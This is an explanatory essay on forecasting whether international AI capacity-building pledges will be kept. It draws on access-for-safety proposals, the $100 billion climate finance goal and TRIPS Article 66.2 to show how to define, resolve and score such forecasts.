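# Forecasting whether international AI capacity-building pledges will be honored

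## What is promised, by whom, and in exchange for what

International AI capacity-building pledges are promises to help poorer or less advanced countries use, adapt, build or govern artificial intelligence. Governments, UN bodies, development banks and companies make these pledges, offering help such as computing power, training, money and access to AI models. Under some proposals, the recipient country would in return accept inspections, safety rules or limits on its own AI development. Forecasting whether providers will honor a pledge means estimating, before the deadline, how likely the promised help is to arrive.

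The provider is the party that promises help, and the recipient is the party that is promised it. The implementation gap is the difference between what the provider promised and what it delivered by the promised date. If a government promises a university network 1,000 AI chips by the end of 2027 and has delivered 400 by then, the gap is 600 chips.

### Kinds of help and kinds of promise

Capacity-building is help that lets a country use, adapt, build or govern a technology, such as training, equipment, data, money or advice. A course that teaches civil servants to test an AI system is one example. Technology transfer is narrower and means that those who hold a technology pass equipment, know-how or rights to use it to those who do not, for instance by licensing them to copy an AI system's design. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the two separately.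 It cites the assistance programmes of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization (WTO) as precedents for capacity-building, and the technology provisions of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, as the precedent for technology transfer.

Benefit sharing is the broadest of these terms. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define it as efforts to widen and speed up other countries' access to the economic or social gains from AI. Because this definition requires only efforts, a provider can meet it and still leave a large implementation gap. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the word "sharing" may describe a relationship that closely resembles dependency.

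Promises also differ in how binding they are. In a voluntary pledge, the provider states what it intends to do but takes on no legal duty. One example is COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, written for the 2026 UN climate conference. Its signatories commit to strengthening support for AI in climate work, for example through better access to computing capacity, data and training for developing countries, especially the least developed countries (LDCs), which are those on the UN's list of countries with the lowest income and weakest development indicators. They also affirm that the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations", so a signatory that delivered nothing would break no rule.

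A treaty duty is binding in international law, but it sometimes requires very little. In the draft text *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on measures to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. This is a best-endeavour clause, which requires a party to try, encourage or facilitate, but not to achieve a result. A state could attend meetings for ten years and plausibly claim to have complied. Forecasters may therefore find a voluntary pledge with a sum and a date easier to judge than a binding duty to try.

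In an access-for-cooperation bargain, one side supplies technology or its benefits and the other accepts limits, inspections or safety rules. Such a deal relies on conditionality, meaning that one side's duty depends on the other's performance. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, gives an example in which the United States might offer monitored access to private cutting-edge models to draw other states into a coalition on safe AI development.

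### Three things to share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production: the resources that go into AI systems, the systems themselves, and the money they earn.

Development resources include skilled people, data, knowledge of training methods and compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. In 2024, for example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab for Nairobi to support local organisations developing AI services, as part of a $1 billion digital package for Kenya. Companies control this kind of sharing, but governments also have some control because the United States and its allies restrict exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

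Access to AI systems can mean a finished application, or a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's own machines. The most sought-after access is to frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A state can pay for access, but the seller still controls the product. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, for example, authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. Price is an obstacle in low-income countries, where in January 2025 a year's ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average annual income per person.

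Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the models and nobody can withdraw access afterwards.

The third option is to share financial proceeds. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, an AI company would commit in advance to donate part of its profits above a very high threshold, and a trust or an international body could manage the distribution. The company would control the money until it paid. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, a cap on investors' returns with any excess going to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues note that by January 2025 the press had reported that OpenAI planned to move away from the cap to make itself more attractive to investors. A company gives up little when it promises to share hypothetical profits, but it is more tempted to revise the promise as the profits come nearer.

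These options also differ in which side is exposed if the other backs out. A provider can switch off cloud computing or a model connection within hours. But the recipient keeps physical chips and published model parameters, so a provider that supplied them in exchange for safety commitments has lost most of its leverage if the recipient later drops those commitments.

Delivery does not guarantee much benefit either. Chips are of limited use without engineers, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, adds that models that perform well in English can do markedly worse in underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of those languages. A provider could therefore fully keep its promise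 and change little, so a forecaster has to decide whether to predict delivery or benefit.

### Why providers promise

Providers most readily cite development as their motive. Dennis and colleagues cite UN figures showing that only 17% of the targets for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development aims for 2030, are on track, and AI might help in health, farming and education. Recipients press hardest for a related aim, technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report from the United Nations, describes their call for a larger role in writing the rules.

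Providers also have self-interested motives. Subsidised access builds a customer base in growing markets and can keep a rival's products out. It can also win diplomatic support, for instance for export controls that work only if other countries enforce them. It can improve safety too, because a state that expects a share of the gains has less reason to cut corners in a race to build its own frontier systems, or to stay outside an agreement on common standards. However, drawing on models of AI competition, Dennis and colleagues caution that sharing the technology itself may narrow the gap between leader and follower, and so tempt the follower into a race it would otherwise have skipped.

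Wiaterek and Snoeij doubt that the altruistic motives matter much. They think rivalry between the United States and China shapes who gets what, and that fairness barely affects decisions. That may be too bleak, and even if they are right, a self-interested promise can still be reliable. A company that wants Kenyan customers has a reason to open its Nairobi lab whether or not anyone holds it to its word. The promise becomes less reliable if the company loses interest in those customers, so a forecaster who knows the motive can watch for changes in it.

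Self-interest also makes it harder to judge a pledge's additionality, which is the part of the delivered help that the provider would not have given without the pledge. If a company would have built a data centre anyway, it will probably keep a pledge to build one, but the pledge will have added nothing. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously because market forces already spread AI widely. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models hundreds of millions of times in total.

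### Bargains that trade access for safety

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), an essay loosely inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, provides the template for an access-for-cooperation bargain in AI. Member states would commit to regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, to share the benefits of safe systems (especially with members in the Global South), and to work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. The shared benefits are meant to compensate members for accepting regulation and restraint, and the controls on outsiders are meant to stop non-members from undercutting those who comply.

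The scheme relies on control of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe says the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of that chain's value, so they can deny a state the hardware that frontier AI needs. An international organisation would issue safety standards, which members would write into domestic law. Its experts would carry out inspections, and members would also review one another. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

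O'Keefe wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what the benefits should be. The options include subsidised access to models, help in tailoring them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training and cash. He warns that a recipient might defect and keep the chips or model parameters it had received, but he gives less attention to the risk that a provider shares less than it promised. The threat of expulsion is serious for a country that imports its chips, but would do much less to deter the United States from breaking its promises. O'Keefe concedes that funding has been a persistent problem in arms control, and that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined.

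*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI governance programme in December 2025, starts from the countries that stand to miss out on AI's benefits. It defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of, and access to, AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer together with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The framework therefore makes safety part of benefit sharing itself, whereas O'Keefe treats sharing as compensation for the burdens of safety. It also sets out what recipient countries need in place before they can use the help.

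*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes mechanisms for some of this: pooled patents, public AI infrastructure with shared models and computing credits, and coalitions of countries with the same shortage, whether of compute or skills.

Most of the institutions that might host such deals are new. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in 2025, and UN News (2026) gave 6 July 2026 as the opening date of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization the same month, with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). In September the heads of six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,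 a set of safety controls and audits that is voluntary, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Barbados and the UN scheduled a special summit on AI safety for 23 November. Just before the summit, the UN panel advised that countries can also build AI capacity by adapting open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). If the panel is right, the owners of frontier models will get somewhat less cooperation in exchange for access than they may hope. Pledges of help range from a UN Global Fund for AI to an African programme that its backers are trying to move "from launch to delivery", according to the UN's development agency, UNDP (2026).

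### What a broken promise costs

A failed pledge can leave the recipient worse off than no pledge would have. Suppose a health ministry expects five years of subsidised access to a foreign model. It designs its clinics' software around that model and turns down a slower plan to train its own engineers on an open-weight one. In the second year the provider withdraws. The ministry now has software that does not run and no staff who could replace it, so it must buy access at whatever price and on whatever political terms the provider sets. Dennis and colleagues warn more generally that a recipient that had planned on the benefits could end up more vulnerable and more dependent than before. A provider can also extract concessions just by threatening to withdraw. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think-tank group that advises the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and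 reversible" and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses.

In an access-for-cooperation bargain, a broken pledge harms more than the recipient. Access is promised in exchange for inspections or restraint, so a government that stops receiving it has a good argument at home for ending the inspections, and other members will notice. Even before anyone defaults, a state that thinks the access will never come has little reason to accept the limits at all. Dennis and colleagues expect such scepticism because rich countries have often missed their aid commitments and international promises are hard to enforce.

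### Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster can decide how sceptical to be partly by counting how often similar promises were kept. Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by 1 June. The owner could study the builder's plans and manner, or could ask twenty neighbours who had similar work done. If seven of the twenty kitchens were ready on time, the owner has a starting estimate of 35%. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to forecast from. The 35% is the base rate, the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. The owner can then raise the estimate if the cabinets have already arrived, or lower it if the builder has taken on three other jobs.

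The hard part of setting a base rate for AI pledges is choosing which past pledges to compare them with. Foreign aid is an obvious comparison, but its base rate is probably too low for a training programme with a budget, a host university and an opening date. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries, about 16%, exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. That target names no recipient or project, and meeting it is a large expense every year.

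## Turning a pledge into a question with a clear answer

Someone has to decide what "kept" means before a forecaster can calculate a base rate. The homeowner could count seven finished kitchens because few people would argue about whether a kitchen was ready on 1 June. Pledges of AI help are seldom that clear, and two careful people can disagree about whether the same spending fulfilled a pledge. So a forecaster writes down in advance which facts would settle the question.

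### Writing the question

Suppose, as before, that a government promises a university network 1,000 AI chips by the end of 2027. "Will the government keep its promise?" is too loose to forecast. The forecaster has to fix six details:

1. Name the provider. If the government pays a cloud company to install the chips, decide whether the company's delivery counts as the government's.
2. Name the thing promised. "AI chips" could cover ten-year-old graphics cards, so the question needs a model or a minimum performance.
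3. State the amount and the unit. Owning 1,000 chips is very different from renting 1,000 chips for a month.
4. Give the deadline, and a later date for settling the question, because evidence usually appears months afterwards.
5. Name the source that will settle it, such as the network's published equipment inventory, and a second source in case the first never appears.
6. Set the threshold for "honored". Either 1,000 or 950 chips would be defensible, but the forecaster must choose before knowing the count.

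The finished question might read, "Will the government, directly or through a contractor, have delivered at least 950 chips of the named model or better to the network's universities by 31 December 2027, according to an inventory that the network publishes by 30 June 2028?"

The question also needs a rule for what happens if neither source ever appears. "No" is the better answer if their absence is itself evidence that the pledge was not delivered. For example, a fund's accounts may be missing because the fund was never set up. If the absence isn't evidence either way, it makes sense to cancel the question.

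A yes-or-no question also loses information, because 949 chips and no chips both count as failure. Asking it again with thresholds of 250 and 500 chips takes little extra work and mostly solves this problem.

### Six stages of delivery

The arrival of the chips is only one of the points at which somebody could check on the pledge.

| Stage | In the chip example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A minister promises the chips in a speech | Transcript |
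| Legally committed | The government signs a grant agreement | The agreement |
| Budgeted | Parliament sets the money aside | Budget law |
| Paid out | The chips, or the money for them, reach the universities | Delivery records |
| In use by recipients | Researchers run their work on the chips | Usage logs |
| Producing the intended capacity | The universities adapt AI models that they could not adapt before | Independent evaluation |

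A pledge can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. The government may sign the agreement and then lose the budget vote. Or the chips may arrive on time but sit in their crates for a year because the universities cannot afford the electricity. The answer would then be yes if the question was about arrival and no if it was about use.

Some AI pledges are barely past the first stage. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) cites a $60 billion fund that a summit on AI in Africa resolved in early 2025 to establish. The report warns that many aspects of the recent announcements are preliminary and that several of the announcements had no clear source of money.

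The stages do not always come in this order. The same report describes a scheme in which donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay for vaccines over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and the proceeds go immediately to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, which can spend the money years before the donors finish paying.

Capacity is the hardest stage to measure, and indicators that are easier to count, such as national AI strategies, can miss it. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of LDCs had no such strategy, but the Secretary-General's report adds that many countries with one have no clear plan for carrying it out. The UN's scientific panel makes a similar point about hardware and courses. In the summary by UNIN, the UN Innovation Network, figures for compute, models and training "tell only part of the story".

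The stage chosen to count as honoring a pledge can change a forecast a great deal. If 80% of pledges passed each step, then of 100 announced pledges, 80 would become legal commitments, 64 would get a budget, 51 would pay out, 41 would have their resources put to use and 33 would produce the intended capacity. The 80% is invented, but because pledges can fail at each step, an estimate that suits a signed agreement may be far too high for working capacity.

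### The promise of $100 billion a year

The best-documented dispute over whether a group of providers kept a promise is about climate finance. In 2009 developed countries committed "to a goal of mobilizing jointly USD 100 billion per year by 2020" for developing countries (quoted in OECD, *Climate Finance and the USD 100 Billion Goal*, 2020). They later extended the goal to 2025.

The promise had an amount and a date, which is more than many AI pledges have, but its other details were weaker. A group of countries was to provide the money "jointly", and it could come from "a wide variety of sources". Governments never agreed on what counted. Since 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has kept the tally at the donors' request.

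By that tally, the countries missed the target in 2020, with $83.3 billion, and again in 2021, with $89.6 billion. They first met it in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion, according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024). The threshold mattered here too, because a forecaster who had defined "honored" as 85% of the sum would have recorded success in 2021.

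The charity Oxfam estimates that the real value of climate finance is about a third of the official total or less. Its estimate for 2022 is in *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), and its estimates for 2023 and 2024 are in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026). The official totals for 2023 and 2024, and the amounts of private money in them, come from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

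| Year | OECD total ($ billion) | OECD total without private money | Oxfam's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 115.9 | 94.1 | 28–35 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | 109.9 | 31–42.5 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 106.2 | 32.5–44.5 |

Most of the gap comes from loans. In 2022 they made up 69% of public climate finance, or $63.6 billion, and the OECD counts a loan at face value, as if the lender had given all of it away. Kowalzig and colleagues count only the grant element, which is

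grant element = 1 − (present value of expected repayments ÷ face value of the loan).

A lender might offer $100 million at 2% interest, with the whole principal due after ten years. If money costs the lender 5% a year, the repayments are worth about $77 million today. The loan therefore adds $100 million to the OECD's total and about $23 million to Oxfam's. For 2024, Kowalzig and colleagues estimate an average grant element of 34% for governments' concessional loans (those on easier terms than the market offers) and 11% for their other loans. The figure for the World Bank's main lending arm is slightly negative, meaning that the bank could expect to profit.

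The second difference is private money. The OECD includes private investment that public funds helped to attract, while Oxfam counts it as zero because it costs the donor government nothing. Excluding only private money lowers the 2022 total to $94.1 billion and delays the year the countries first reach the goal to 2023.

A smaller part of the gap comes from projects in which climate is only one of several aims. Donors choose what share of such a project to report. Some report 30% and others as much as 100%, while Oxfam's low estimate counts 30% of every such project.

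Neither count resolves the separate dispute over additionality. The OECD leaves out private investment that involved no public intervention, but neither the OECD nor Oxfam checks whether a government moved its own contribution from another aid programme. There is some reason to suspect that this happens. Oxfam expected planned aid cuts to reduce public climate finance from $95.3 billion in 2022 to between $73 billion and $79 billion in 2025, so the money probably came out of aid budgets.

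The official total also mixes commitments with payments. According to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-18* (2020), some governments report one and some the other. The figures for development banks are all commitments. A large loan that a bank approved in 2022 therefore counted toward the goal that year, even if the borrower received the money over the next decade.

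By the wording they chose, the rich countries kept their promise, two years late. "Mobilizing" money from many sources fairly describes what the OECD counts. Kowalzig and colleagues do not dispute this, and say that the reported figures are consistent with how developed countries agreed to measure progress. Their own estimate is a better measure of how much the donors gave up. A forecast could use either measure, as long as the question specifies which.

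AI pledges will raise the same problem. A company that gives away computing credits can value them at list price, although unused capacity may cost it very little to provide.

### Three questions about the Global Fund for AI

Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, called on 18 February 2026 for a Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. He was asking for the money, not promising it, so if the Fund falls short, that alone will not show that any government broke its word. The proposal is still specific enough for three questions:

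1. Creation: By 31 December 2027, will the United Nations have legally established a pooled fund whose main stated purpose is to build AI capacity in developing countries? Either a General Assembly resolution creating the fund or its signed terms of reference, published by the UN office that administers it, will settle the question.
2. Money received: By 31 December 2028, will that fund have received at least $3 billion in cash? The fund's annual financial statement for 2028 will settle the question, if it appears by the end of 2029. Unpaid pledges, loans and donated computing time do not count.
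3. Money disbursed: By 31 December 2030, will the fund have paid out at least $1 billion for AI capacity in developing countries? The fund's annual report for 2030 will settle the question, if it appears by the end of 2031. A transfer to a UN agency counts only once the agency has spent the money.

If no such fund exists by the deadline in a question, the answer to that question is no.

The first deadline is the end of 2027, to allow for a change of leadership at the UN. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office. This deadline gives his successor a year to take up the idea or drop it, whereas a question that closed at the end of 2026 would mostly test whether Guterres could finish in time.

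The wording specifies cash because the UN's 2025 report counts loans, guarantees and equity as "financing", along with grants, so a headline about $3 billion in financing could describe a much smaller gift. The $1 billion in the third question is the bottom of the range the report suggested for the Fund's initial commitment. The second question is also worth asking at $100 million and $1 billion, since a fund could miss its target and still matter to the poorest countries.

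The rule about UN agencies is there because the UN's advisory body on AI found that existing UN funds do not always pay anyone outside the UN system. The third question is about total spending because the 2025 report proposes to publish the Fund's finances only in aggregate. A question about money for a single country, such as Malawi, might never be answered.

The Digital Cooperation Fund's *DCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which has a section on donors and commitments, is a useful model for the source that settles a question. The first question requires a fund whose main purpose is AI capacity because this UN fund already has a funding window for AI governance. Without that requirement, someone could rename the window and claim that the Global Fund had opened.

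### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For yes-or-no questions the formula is

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and o is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the UN will create the Fund on time and a 30% chance that it will receive the $3 billion on time. The UN creates the Fund on time, but the Fund receives less than $3 billion by the deadline. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. A forecaster who said 50% both times would average 0.25, and one who said 100% both times would average 0.5.

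Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a squared error of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

A low score does not necessarily show skill, though. If only one pledge in ten succeeds, someone who forecasts 10% every time, without reading anything about the pledges, will score about 0.09. A forecaster who studies each pledge should score lower than that.

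Scoring a forecast also can't make up for a badly worded question. A 2021 forecast that gave a 90% chance that rich countries would meet the $100 billion goal in 2022 would score an excellent 0.01 using the OECD's count and a very poor 0.81 using Oxfam's.

### Common errors in wording

Vague verbs are the biggest obstacle to writing a clear question. They make a best-endeavour clause easy to satisfy. Article 66.2 of the TRIPS agreement, a well-known case, asks rich countries only for "incentives" to encourage technology transfer to least developed countries. Verbs also change as people retell a promise. Abnett (2026), in the Reuters report *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says*, wrote that wealthy countries had promised to "transfer" $100 billion a year. "Transfer" sounds like a payment, whereas "mobilizing", the verb in the original pledge, can include a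 private bank's loan. It is safer to copy the verb from the original text and then define it.

A provider's pledge to increase something is hard to judge without a clear baseline. In 2021 governments called on developed countries to at least double their finance for adapting to climate change by 2025, compared with 2019. The OECD's figure for public money in 2019 is $18.8 billion, which makes the target $37.6 billion. Including the $1.5 billion of private money raises the target to $40.6 billion. A pledge to double the number of civil servants with AI training is also hard to judge if nobody has counted how many have it now.

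Relabelled money is harder to catch. A ministry can rename an old digital-skills programme "AI capacity-building" and report the whole budget as new help. One safeguard is to count only agreements that the provider signed after the pledge. Those agreements may still use money taken from other aid, so a question about additionality should also compare the provider's total aid before and after the pledge.

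Finally, the only evidence about whether a provider kept its pledge may come from the provider. The OECD builds its climate totals from data that governments and development banks report. When the United States and Iceland had not filed their 2018 reports by September 2020, the OECD used the average of what each had given in 2016 and 2017. That is reasonable for estimating a global total, but it is poor evidence of whether the United States gave what it had pledged for 2018. Recipients' accounts or an independent audit are better evidence. If neither exists, the question should be whether the provider will report reaching the target, which is easier to settle and usually more likely than actually reaching it.

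## Promises about technology that private firms own

A government that promises 1,000 chips can buy and ship them, but one that promises a company's designs, know-how or AI models must pay, persuade or compel the company to share them. Private firms own most frontier AI, so a forecaster needs to know what happened when states promised other technology they did not own.

Three treaties, on trade, climate change and deep-seabed mining, are good test cases. (The ozone treaty faced the same problem, with better results.) The three treaties use very different verbs to state their promises.

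| Provision | Operative words | The least a party must do |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPS, Article 66.2 | Developed countries "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" | Offer some incentive meant to encourage transfer to LDCs |
| UN climate convention, Article 4.5 | Richer countries "shall take all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" | Take some steps, and pay for some where appropriate |
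| Paris Agreement, Article 10.2 | All parties "shall strengthen cooperative action on technology development and transfer" | Cooperate more than before |
| Law of the Sea Convention, Annex III, Article 5 | Every mining contractor undertakes "to make available" its technology | License the technology on commercial terms when asked |
| 1994 agreement on seabed mining, section 5 | Those who want the technology "shall seek to obtain" it on the open market | Cooperate if the seabed authority asks for help |

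Only the original seabed rule obliged a technology's owner to hand it over, and that rule never took effect.

### Trade: a duty to offer incentives

The WTO's TRIPS Agreement has required members to protect patents, copyright and other intellectual property since 1995. Poorer countries accepted this partly because they expected technology in return. In 1989, during the negotiations, Bangladesh asked on behalf of the least-developed countries (LDCs) for exemption from the new rules, technical assistance and better access to technology. *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero, 2018), a paper by two WTO staff members, concludes that the LDCs largely got all three.

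The exemption was the easiest to deliver because it needed only a decision by WTO members. By the time Watal and Caminero wrote, repeated extensions had given LDCs until mid-2021 to apply most of the agreement and until 2033 to apply its rules on pharmaceuticals. The promise about technology became Article 66.2 of the agreement.

The word "shall" makes the duty mandatory, and the article sets no end date. But governments only have to offer their firms incentives, with the aim of helping LDCs build "a sound and viable technological base". They do not have to transfer any technology or make sure their firms do. TRIPS does not define "technology transfer" or "incentives", and the WTO has no official list of developed countries.

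If a government offers a tax credit to any firm that licenses a water-purification process to a company in Malawi, and no firm applies, the government has still done its duty on a literal reading of TRIPS Article 66.2. Moon (2008), *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, cites a stricter reading by the legal scholar Carlos Correa, under which the incentives also have to work.

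For almost four years nobody checked whether countries were carrying out the article. Bangladesh mentioned it in passing at a 1997 meeting of the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that monitors the agreement, and got no immediate reply. In December 1998 Haiti asked how countries were carrying it out, and the first reports arrived the next year. When the WTO's secretariat summarised them in 2000, it usually could not tell whether the help was for least developed countries or for developing countries in general.

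Zambia's delegate, Edward Chisanga, pressed for better reporting, and in February 2003 the Council adopted a decision that requires developed countries to submit a full report every three years and an update in each year between. The countries must describe their incentives, name the agency that offers them and say which firms are eligible. They must also give any available information on how the incentives work in practice, such as what technology was transferred, to which LDCs and on what terms.

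During the negotiations, the European Communities had objected to the last item, arguing that no public list of licensing agreements exists, that know-how often passes informally and that much of the information is a business secret. The final decision exempts confidential business information. The Council also agreed to review the reporting system after three years, but Watal and Caminero found that it had never done so.

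### What the 22% measures

Moon, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, studied whether Article 66.2 had led governments to offer more incentives than they otherwise would have. She read all 56 reports submitted from 1999 to 2007, a total of 830 pages from 21 countries and the European Communities. The reports described 292 separate programmes and policies. For each one, she recorded the funding (if given), the target countries, whether the programme was technical, and whether it transferred any skills, knowledge or technology.

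Of the 292 reported programmes, only 90 (31%) specifically targeted LDCs that belonged to the WTO, and 64 of those (22% of the 292) involved technology transfer. Adding technology transfer programmes for LDCs outside the WTO, to which the article does not apply, raises the total to 84 (29%).

These tests were generous, since Moon counted scholarships in technical subjects, insurance for technology firms that do business in LDCs, and even support for primary education. Some of the programmes that failed had little to do with the article's purpose. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America. Australia listed about $300 million of governance aid to LDCs without identifying any technical part. Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries take up technology that others offered.

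The 22% figure is unsuitable as a base rate for promises of technology because its denominator is whatever governments chose to report. A country with four genuine programmes scores 100% if it reports only those four. If it adds 16 unrelated aid projects to make the report look fuller, it scores 20%, although the LDCs receive the same help. The figure shows how poorly the reports matched the obligation, but not what share of countries complied or how much technology arrived.

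Counting reports avoids the problem of defining technology transfer. Watal and Caminero did this for 2003 to 2016, using a UN list of developed countries as a guide. They treated the European Union as a single reporter alongside eight other countries, and calculated that the nine had submitted 104 of the 126 annual reports they should have, or 83%. Iceland never sent one. The EU's member states sent 135 national reports out of a possible 364, or 37%, but using that rate means assuming that every member state had its own incentives to report on, in addition to the EU's.

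Reporting was fairly good among the main providers once the 2003 decision had set a timetable. A country's reporting record does not prove whether it offered incentives. But no country reported before 1999, so the improvement suggests that providers respond to a specific duty with a deadline, at least when the duty is only to send a document.

### Did the article add anything?

Correa examined the 2006 reports for a UN trade and development paper and concluded that developed countries had generally failed to meet their obligation. He applied a stricter test than Moon did, requiring "a credible relationship between the incentive and the outcome", which a seminar on patent law would probably not meet.

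Moon's 2011 update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs*, found little evidence that Article 66.2 had produced significant incentives beyond business as usual. This does not show that the article had no effect, because the reports could hardly have revealed one. In the first study, only Sweden had explicitly linked a particular programme to the article. Only half the programmes came with a funding figure, and many of those figures covered an entire aid budget. The EU, for example, reported €3.9 billion for private investment without indicating how much went to technology projects in LDCs.

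Nobody recorded which incentives developed countries offered before 1995, so there is also no baseline for measuring how much they added afterwards. Watal and Caminero acknowledge that, in the worst case, the article may only have made existing incentives more visible.

The recipients could have supplied some of the missing evidence, but by 2016 no LDC had reported any on-the-ground assessment to the Council. Their delegations in Geneva are small and cover many WTO committees and UN agencies, so they have had little time to read hundreds of pages of reports a year. Since 2008 the WTO has held annual workshops where they can question the providers. In 2011 the LDCs proposed a standard form with 14 headings, one of which was "Outcomes/impact". Several countries adopted much of the form, and their reports became easier to read but still did not show clearly what the programmes achieved.

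Governments demonstrably skipped reports, listed aid unrelated to Article 66.2 and never reviewed the reporting system. How much technology reached LDCs because of the article is unknown, and for the early years it will probably stay unknown. A forecaster should therefore count the skipped reports as failures but leave technology transfer unscored, because counting every unmeasured result as a broken promise would make the base rate look worse than the evidence allows.

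### The developed countries' defence

Developed countries have a fairly good legal case. The United States told the Council in 2000 that a country already complying with the article did not need to introduce anything new. The wording does not contradict this, since the article requires incentives but not additional ones.

They also argue that the reports understate their work. Many programmes cover a whole region, and the EU maintains that separating out the LDC share would be misleading. The reports are only meant to illustrate the kinds of help on offer. Watal and Caminero found some evidence of understatement, including projects in LDCs that Finland's development finance company listed on its website but Finland had not reported to the WTO.

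Least developed countries have sometimes failed to press their case. In 2003 Bangladesh complained that the reports did not meet basic requirements. The American delegate asked which part of the US report fell short and offered to meet separately, but no one answered the question.

The defence is less convincing where it relies on private ownership. *Panel* (Saez, 2008) reports that at a Geneva panel in 2008, Sergio Balibrea of the European Commission pointed out that most technology is in the private sector and that incentives sometimes cannot overcome a firm's doubts about a market. That is true, but it is also the reason for having incentives. Dominique Foray, an economist on the same panel, said that a food company will improve a cocoa supplier's processing without a subsidy, because it profits from cheaper cocoa, but has no such reason to help a local entrepreneur develop a product for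 the local market. Transfers of the second kind need public money, and Australia's delegate once told the TRIPS Council that paying firms and institutions was possibly among the most effective ways to meet the article's aims.

Training in intellectual property is the most awkward item on the providers' list. Japan and others report courses for patent officials, arguing that firms share technology more readily where the law protects it. LDCs object that such courses belong under a separate article on technical assistance. Moon also notes a concern that some of the advice given has hindered technology transfer by encouraging stricter protection than TRIPS requires. A provider can thus fulfil its promise with help that mainly serves its own exporters. An AI company could similarly fulfil a pledge with courses that teach officials to use only its own products.

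### The same argument in 2026

In October 2000 the WTO's General Council asked the TRIPS Council to consider drawing up a list of suitable incentives. Twenty-five years later, members were still discussing whether to have one. The latest proposal comes from the G-90, a coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries. It would make the list voluntary and create no new duties. The incentives it suggests include tax exemptions for firms that transfer technology, extra points in government tenders for bidders with a transfer plan, and licences for publicly funded inventions.

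The General Council discussed the proposal in December 2025 but could not agree on a decision, according to South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, supports the proposal, but its paper contains some evidence in the providers' favour. The G-90 took several of its examples, including matching funds for private investors and help with export finance, from the reports that developed countries submitted in 2024. These examples are much closer to the article's wording than governance aid or a patent database.

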